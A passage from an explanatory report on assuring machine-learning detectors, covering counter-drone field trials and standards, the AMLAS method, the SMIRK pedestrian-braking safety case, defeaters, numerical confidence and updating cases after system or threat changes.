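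Some information could be released with little risk. Readers could judge how much evidence exists from the number of flights, the hours of drone-free recording, the types of drone and the weather, none of which would reveal any system's weak spots. Results for unnamed systems would at least show what the market can achieve, though with few participants readers might easily guess which system is which.

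Outside the project, law enforcement agencies have run their own tests at critical sites, and INTERPOL published a report on a drone countermeasure exercise in 2022. But according to the 2025 paper, such trials are very costly and their results are hard to transfer to other environments. A detection rate measured at one airport depends on that airport's layout, radio noise and bird life as well as on the system.

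### Standards for airports and for everyone else

A EUROCAE working group writes more specific documents for airports together with RTCA, EUROCAE's American counterpart. The FAA is involved on the American side. ED-286 describes the setting in which a counter-drone system works in controlled airspace and the services it has to provide. EUROCAE's *System Performance and Interoperability Requirements for Non-Cooperative UAS Detection Systems* (ED-322, 2023) builds on it with performance requirements for detecting drones that don't broadcast their presence.

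In *C-UAS System*, Lupton (2025), the working group's secretary, describes four measures as essential: the probability that the system updates a drone's position, the accuracy of that position, the number of false reports and the delay before a report arrives. Like the COURAGEOUS metrics, these apply to the system's output, so the manufacturer can choose the sensors. They resemble the measures used for air traffic surveillance, which makes sense for an alert that goes to a control tower. ED-286 was being revised at the time.

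The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is working on documents for all kinds of site. ISO 16746 gives users guidance on specifying a safe and effective system, and ISO 16747 gives manufacturers guidance on designing one. Both were committee drafts in April 2025, and Lupton still listed them as work in progress that June. A third project, ISO 25216, would grade components by performance. Grades could help buyers more than general guidance, provided they are based on a common test.

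Germany and the United Kingdom are developing their own test standards. In 2017, researchers for the US National Nuclear Security Administration described test procedures, performance measures and the analysis needed for counter-drone systems, but their approach was never adopted as a standard.

### What a field trial adds, and what it leaves open

An image test set shows whether the detector can recognise a drone that is already in the picture. In the field, the radar first has to detect the drone, and the camera has to turn towards it, focus and track it. The detector then has to recognise the drone, and the alert has to reach a screen in time. Even a detector with excellent recall on stored images cannot find a drone if the camera turns two seconds too late to capture it. Only a trial of the complete system measures that delay and the effects of radio interference and buildings in the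 way.

Black-box testing makes it hard to tell which part of a system detected a drone. Most commercial drones exchange radio signals with their pilots, and a receiver that has those signals in its library can detect the drones without the camera. A system could therefore report every drone in a trial while its learned detector contributed nothing, and the camera would not be properly tested until an intruder flew a pre-programmed route without radio signals. CEN's list of things to record includes whether the system indicates which technology determined a drone's position. A claim about the detector needs that record, as well as some flights with the radio receiver switched off.

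The number of flights also restricts what a trial can show. The Belgian trial lasted four days. At 50 flights a day, a system that missed none of the 200 would have an upper bound of about 1.5% on its miss rate, six times the imaginary airport's limit. If five radars had to take turns, each would get 40 flights, and the bound for a radar with no misses would be about 7%. Four eight-hour days without a false alert would give an upper bound of about 0.09 false alerts an hour, but the airport's limit is 0.05. These figures assume independent results, which is optimistic for flights at one site in one week.

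The organisers also can't control the weather. A trial in a clear week provides no evidence about performance in fog, and postponing it until fog arrives is expensive when several companies have brought their equipment. The method includes a recommendation to test in summer, when the trees are in full leaf and hide drones best. This is a sensible way to make the test harder, but it leaves out snow and low winter sun.

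Perhaps the hardest limitation to remove is that everyone knows the dates of a trial. Even when flights are blind and the route is concealed, participants know that someone is about to fly. Companies can send their best engineers, update their signal libraries and help choose where the sensors go. Because a drone is likely to appear during a trial, companies can also lower the confidence threshold, and operators are alert.

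An airport can correct for this after installation by flying its weekly test drones at times the operators don't know in advance, while the system runs at its everyday settings. Air traffic control would have to know about each flight, but the operators and the manufacturer don't need to be told.

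## How is the evidence assembled into a case, and how is the case challenged?

After a field trial, an airport might have flight logs, dataset checks, image tests, a threat model and a written ODD. None of these shows by itself that the detector is good enough. Someone has to explain how they support a claim about the system, and someone else has to look for where they fail to support it.

Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation, the most common format, the main claim is a box at the top. Lines lead down to narrower claims and then to the evidence, while boxes at the side hold assumptions and context such as the ODD. Bloomfield and colleagues use a similar notation and add a "side claim" at each step, which explains why the lower claims are enough to establish the upper one. Suppose a team splits "the system detects drones in all permitted weather" into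 separate claims for clear skies, rain and fog. The side claim is that the ODD permits no other weather, and a reviewer can reject it by showing that the ODD also permits snow.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building such an argument about a learned component. It grew out of the argument patterns of Picardi and colleagues. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the six stages of AMLAS using a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car. The detector is only an illustration, so the paper reports no real test results for it.

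| Stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The detector meets its share of the car's safety requirements in a stated environment | Hazard analysis, system description, ODD |
| Requirements | The machine-learning requirements keep the intent of the safety requirements | Expert review or simulation |
| Data | The data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Label checks, counts of images per condition |
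| Learning | The model is suitable and meets the requirements on the developers' own test data | Development log, internal test results |
| Verification | The model meets the requirements on data its developers never had | Independent tests, mathematical proofs where feasible |
| Deployment | The model still meets the requirements in the car | Tests on the car's computer, monitoring plan |

Scoping produces three requirements for the example. The detector has to find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

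The requirements stage turns these three requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which must also hold in specified amounts of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. This is the weakest step in the example because a detector that finds the sign in 90% of frames and never returns a false box has an average precision of 0.90 but fails the 95% requirement. Paterson and colleagues say that developers must show that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements, but testing those three directly would be simpler.

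For the data stage, developers need images of every viable combination of conditions, and the published list allows up to 1,728 combinations. In the example, they find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones. Their images come from Germany but the car will drive in the UK, so they remove images showing signs that British roads don't use. A reviewer could object that this isn't enough, because British traffic keeps left and most signs stand on the other side of the road.

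During learning, the developers start from a network trained for a self-driving truck and log the reason for each decision. If several candidates meet the requirements, they choose the one with the best balance between misses and false detections.

A separate team then verifies the model on images chosen to be difficult, such as half-hidden signs in fog and low light. The team also adds artificial fog until the model fails, to check that it fails only in thicker fog than the car is expected to encounter.

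At deployment, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the network's numbers less precisely, so engineers repeat the verification tests on that computer.

A team can complete all six AMLAS stages and still have a weak case. The scoping argument assumes that the hazard analysis was right, but AMLAS leaves that analysis to the wider safety process. Paterson and colleagues also list open questions, including how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the data criteria from a safety perspective.

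### A complete case: SMIRK

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to a working system and presents the whole safety case. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLO model looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the detection resembles the training data, and simple rules reject physically implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

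The ODD is deliberately very small. It covers a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, no other traffic and a top speed of 70 km/h. At most one pedestrian is present, standing still or moving in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something else ("ghost braking"). Their numerical requirements come largely from earlier research and an example in the AMLAS guidance, not from an acceptable number of collisions. An independent team tested the detector on 208,884 simulated images:

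| Requirement | Detector alone | With familiarity check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m: at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m: at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m: at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses: at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The system also had to place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position and process ten images a second, and it did both easily. For the last row of the table, the written requirement allows 1% of sequences to fail, but the results table in the paper allows 3%. The complete system does not meet the written requirement.

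The familiarity check uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so SMIRK rejects a detection if the error in the rebuilt image exceeds a threshold. Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. That version detected nightfall and heavy fog but missed unfamiliar objects, which change too few pixels, so they switched to the area inside the detector's box. The check is unreliable at close range, and SMIRK doesn't use it within 10 metres. Once the check rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter.

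The check removed every false detection of a cube or pyramid, which stood in for non-pedestrians. But it also raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The published breakdown shows that 92% of these extra misses involved one figure, a male construction worker. The only other people in the verification images were a businesswoman and a child, and the training images showed three different people in casual or business clothes. The check probably rejected detections of the worker because his work clothes differed from the clothes in the training images.

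The complete system's average miss rate is 3.2%, but the published counts show that it misses the construction worker in about 9% of images within 50 metres. That exceeds the 7% limit, and a separate requirement is that detection must not depend on a person's appearance. Borg and colleagues concluded that the system met every requirement, but they calculated separate results against the requirements only for children, the group on which the detector by itself performed worst.

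They then tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost full speed. In another 13 scenarios, which used simple shapes instead of pedestrians, SMIRK never braked. It also passed when the testers repeated all 38 scenarios with small random changes. Only four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios featured the construction worker.

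Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They say that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they have not systematically analysed how the case would carry over to one. The simulated world contains only what a script puts there, so it included very few things that the detector could mistake for a person. All the simple shapes had the same crude radar signature, and more realistic signatures might have changed the results. The case also leaves out deliberate attacks and interactions with the car's other driver-assistance systems.

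The SMIRK team still argues that the evidence is enough to show that SMIRK's learned component is safe within its ODD. The results for the construction worker and for five-image sequences make that hard to accept. However, outsiders can find these problems only because the team published its data, which most companies don't do.

### Looking for reasons why a claim might be false

A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a claim. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish reasons to think the claim is false from reasons to think the evidence doesn't support it. If the claim is "the system detects drones at dusk", a drone that the detector missed at dusk is a reason of the first kind. Discovering that every dusk flight followed the same route is a reason of the second kind, because the claim may still be true.

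People who write a case tend to look for evidence in its favour, so a list of common defeaters can help them and their reviewers. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters from six safety arguments into seven categories: faulty logic, operating context, invalid evidence, poor requirements, system structure, deliberate attack and uncertainty. Each defeater is written as an "unless" clause. For example, a small drone's battery has enough charge for the flight, unless its battery monitor is uncalibrated.

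Six arguments is a small sample. Gohar and colleagues also acknowledge that the categories overlap and that fixed categories might discourage people from thinking of new problems. A reviewer with this list would know to ask whether SMIRK's test data was adequate, but would still have to break the results down by person to find the construction worker.

The argument templates that Bloomfield and colleagues wrote for Dstl pair typical defeaters with possible answers. Three of these defeaters would be serious for the imaginary airport's drone detector.

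Based on its trial flights, the airport claims that the detector misses at most 1 intruder in 400. This claim holds unless the trial drones differ from the intruders' drones. The templates include suggestions to compare the features of the two sets of data and justify how the team collected them. The airport could compare its trial drones with those that police have seized nearby, though these may have been the easiest to catch. If the comparison isn't convincing, the airport can fly more types of drone or limit the claim to the types it has flown.

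The airport might also claim that false alerts are rare because the detector produces few false positives per image. This argument fails if the metric doesn't match the hazard, and the mismatch can be large, as it was for SMIRK. Its published totals imply that about 1,000 of the 208,884 verification images showed a cube or pyramid, and that the detector alone reported a pedestrian in roughly 460 of these. The detector was wrong on nearly half of the images that tested for ghost braking, but its overall false-positive rate was only 0.47% because almost all the other images showed pedestrians. Without the familiarity check, SMIRK would have had little protection against ghost braking. Similarly, a low false-positive rate on images that nearly all show drones is not evidence that the detector will rarely mistake gulls for drones.

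Correlated failures undermine any claim that relies on a backup. One example in the templates uses two cameras, each with a recall of 0.85, and puts the chance that both miss a vehicle at about 2% (0.15 × 0.15). If the second camera misses 60% of the vehicles that the first one misses, the chance is 9%. Bloomfield and colleagues include an analysis of whether the cameras fail independently in the evidence for this claim, and recommend a worst-case figure if possible. For the airport, the most direct check is to count the trial flights on which both sensors missed the drone, including flights in fog and flights with trees behind the drone.

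### Should confidence be a number?

Once reviewers have dealt with the defeaters they can find, some doubt remains. Engineers disagree about whether to express it as a number.

Several methods turn evidence into a numerical degree of confidence in a claim. One is Bayesian updating, as in the conservative calculation for the sign detector. Another is Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. Suppose the trial flights justify a belief of 0.8 in a claim and the simulations justify 0.7, with the rest uncommitted. Dempster's rule combines them into a belief of 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94. Subjective logic splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In a common version, 8 successful flights with no failures give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2, while 198 give a belief of 0.99 and an uncertainty of 0.01.

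The best argument for putting numbers on confidence is that small doubts add up without people noticing. If a case needs ten claims to be true and an assessor is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60% if the doubts are independent. A reviewer who marks each claim "adequate" could easily approve the whole case. With numbers, the assessor can also see which doubt is largest, and so where more testing would help most.

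The best argument against them is that a calculation can't account for a claim that nobody included. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, give an example in which a system enlarges every predicted box so that it contains the whole pedestrian. The argument has two supporting claims:

1. The detector behaves in use as it does on the training data.
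2. On the training data, boxes made 1.9 times wider and 1.2 times higher always cover the box that annotators drew.

If an assessor is 100% confident in both, Dempster's rule gives 100% confidence that the enlarged boxes will cover pedestrians in use. But when Cheng and colleagues translated the argument into formal logic, they found that the conclusion doesn't follow without the further claim that the annotators' boxes always contain the whole pedestrian. They conclude that the calculated confidence is only an upper bound.

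Their solution, a computer-checked proof, finds gaps of this kind but doesn't show that the claims are true. The proof relies on the first claim, which they call "extremely strong" and which much of the work on distribution shift contradicts. The numerical methods also need inputs that are hard to defend. In the Dempster-Shafer example, if the flights and the simulations were both in clear weather, the figure of 0.94 counts some of the same evidence twice.

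Bloomfield and colleagues say that calculating confidence in an argument is a research topic and that it will often be qualitative. Their template keeps the confidence from a statistical test separate from doubt about the test's assumptions, which seems the most sensible approach for now. The airport could report an upper bound of 1 in 400 at 95% confidence, and then list the defeaters that its reviewers couldn't fully answer. Multiplying the 95% by a guess about the trial drones would make the result look more precise than it is.

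### When the system or the threat changes

A case describes one version of a system in one environment. Paterson and colleagues apply the deployment stage to every update, but many changes also affect earlier stages. For the airport, the work might look like this:

| Change | Earliest stage affected | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New computer or software library | Deployment | Verification tests on the new equipment |
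| Retrained network | Learning | Internal tests, new verification flights, monitor thresholds, tests on the equipment |
| New camera | Data | Checks that the old images still represent what the camera records, then all later stages |
| New type of drone or tactic | Scoping | Threat model, hazard analysis and requirements, then all later stages they affect |

It is easy to forget to recalibrate a monitor's threshold after changing the network. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that this is necessary after any change if the monitor uses a confidence value that the network itself produces.

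If developers retrain the network on drones that it missed in the verification flights, they need new flights for the next test. They can still replay the old flights to check quickly whether the new version misses any drones that the previous one detected.

A new threat can invalidate the case even if the system hasn't changed. The airport's requirements are based on a drone flying at 20 metres per second. The alert takes 12 seconds, which leaves the tower 38 seconds to stop traffic. A drone flying at 40 metres per second would leave only 13 seconds, which is too little time even if the detector performed exactly as before.

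Using a system can also reveal hazards that the original analysis missed. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose developers had to revisit their hazard analysis after deployment. One new hazard was that the system could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. A monitor that checked only whether the diagnosis was correct would not have caught this error.

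Updating a case properly takes time, and waiting is risky too. Suppose intruders start using a drone that the detector often misses, and a retrained version finds it. Demonstrating the airport's limit again would take 1,200 flights without a miss, and the old version would go on missing the new drone in the meantime. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend weighing the risk of updating against the risk of not updating, and suggest introducing changes gradually. The airport could install the retrained version on a few cameras first and keep the old one running on the rest. It would then need evidence for each version and for how the two work together.
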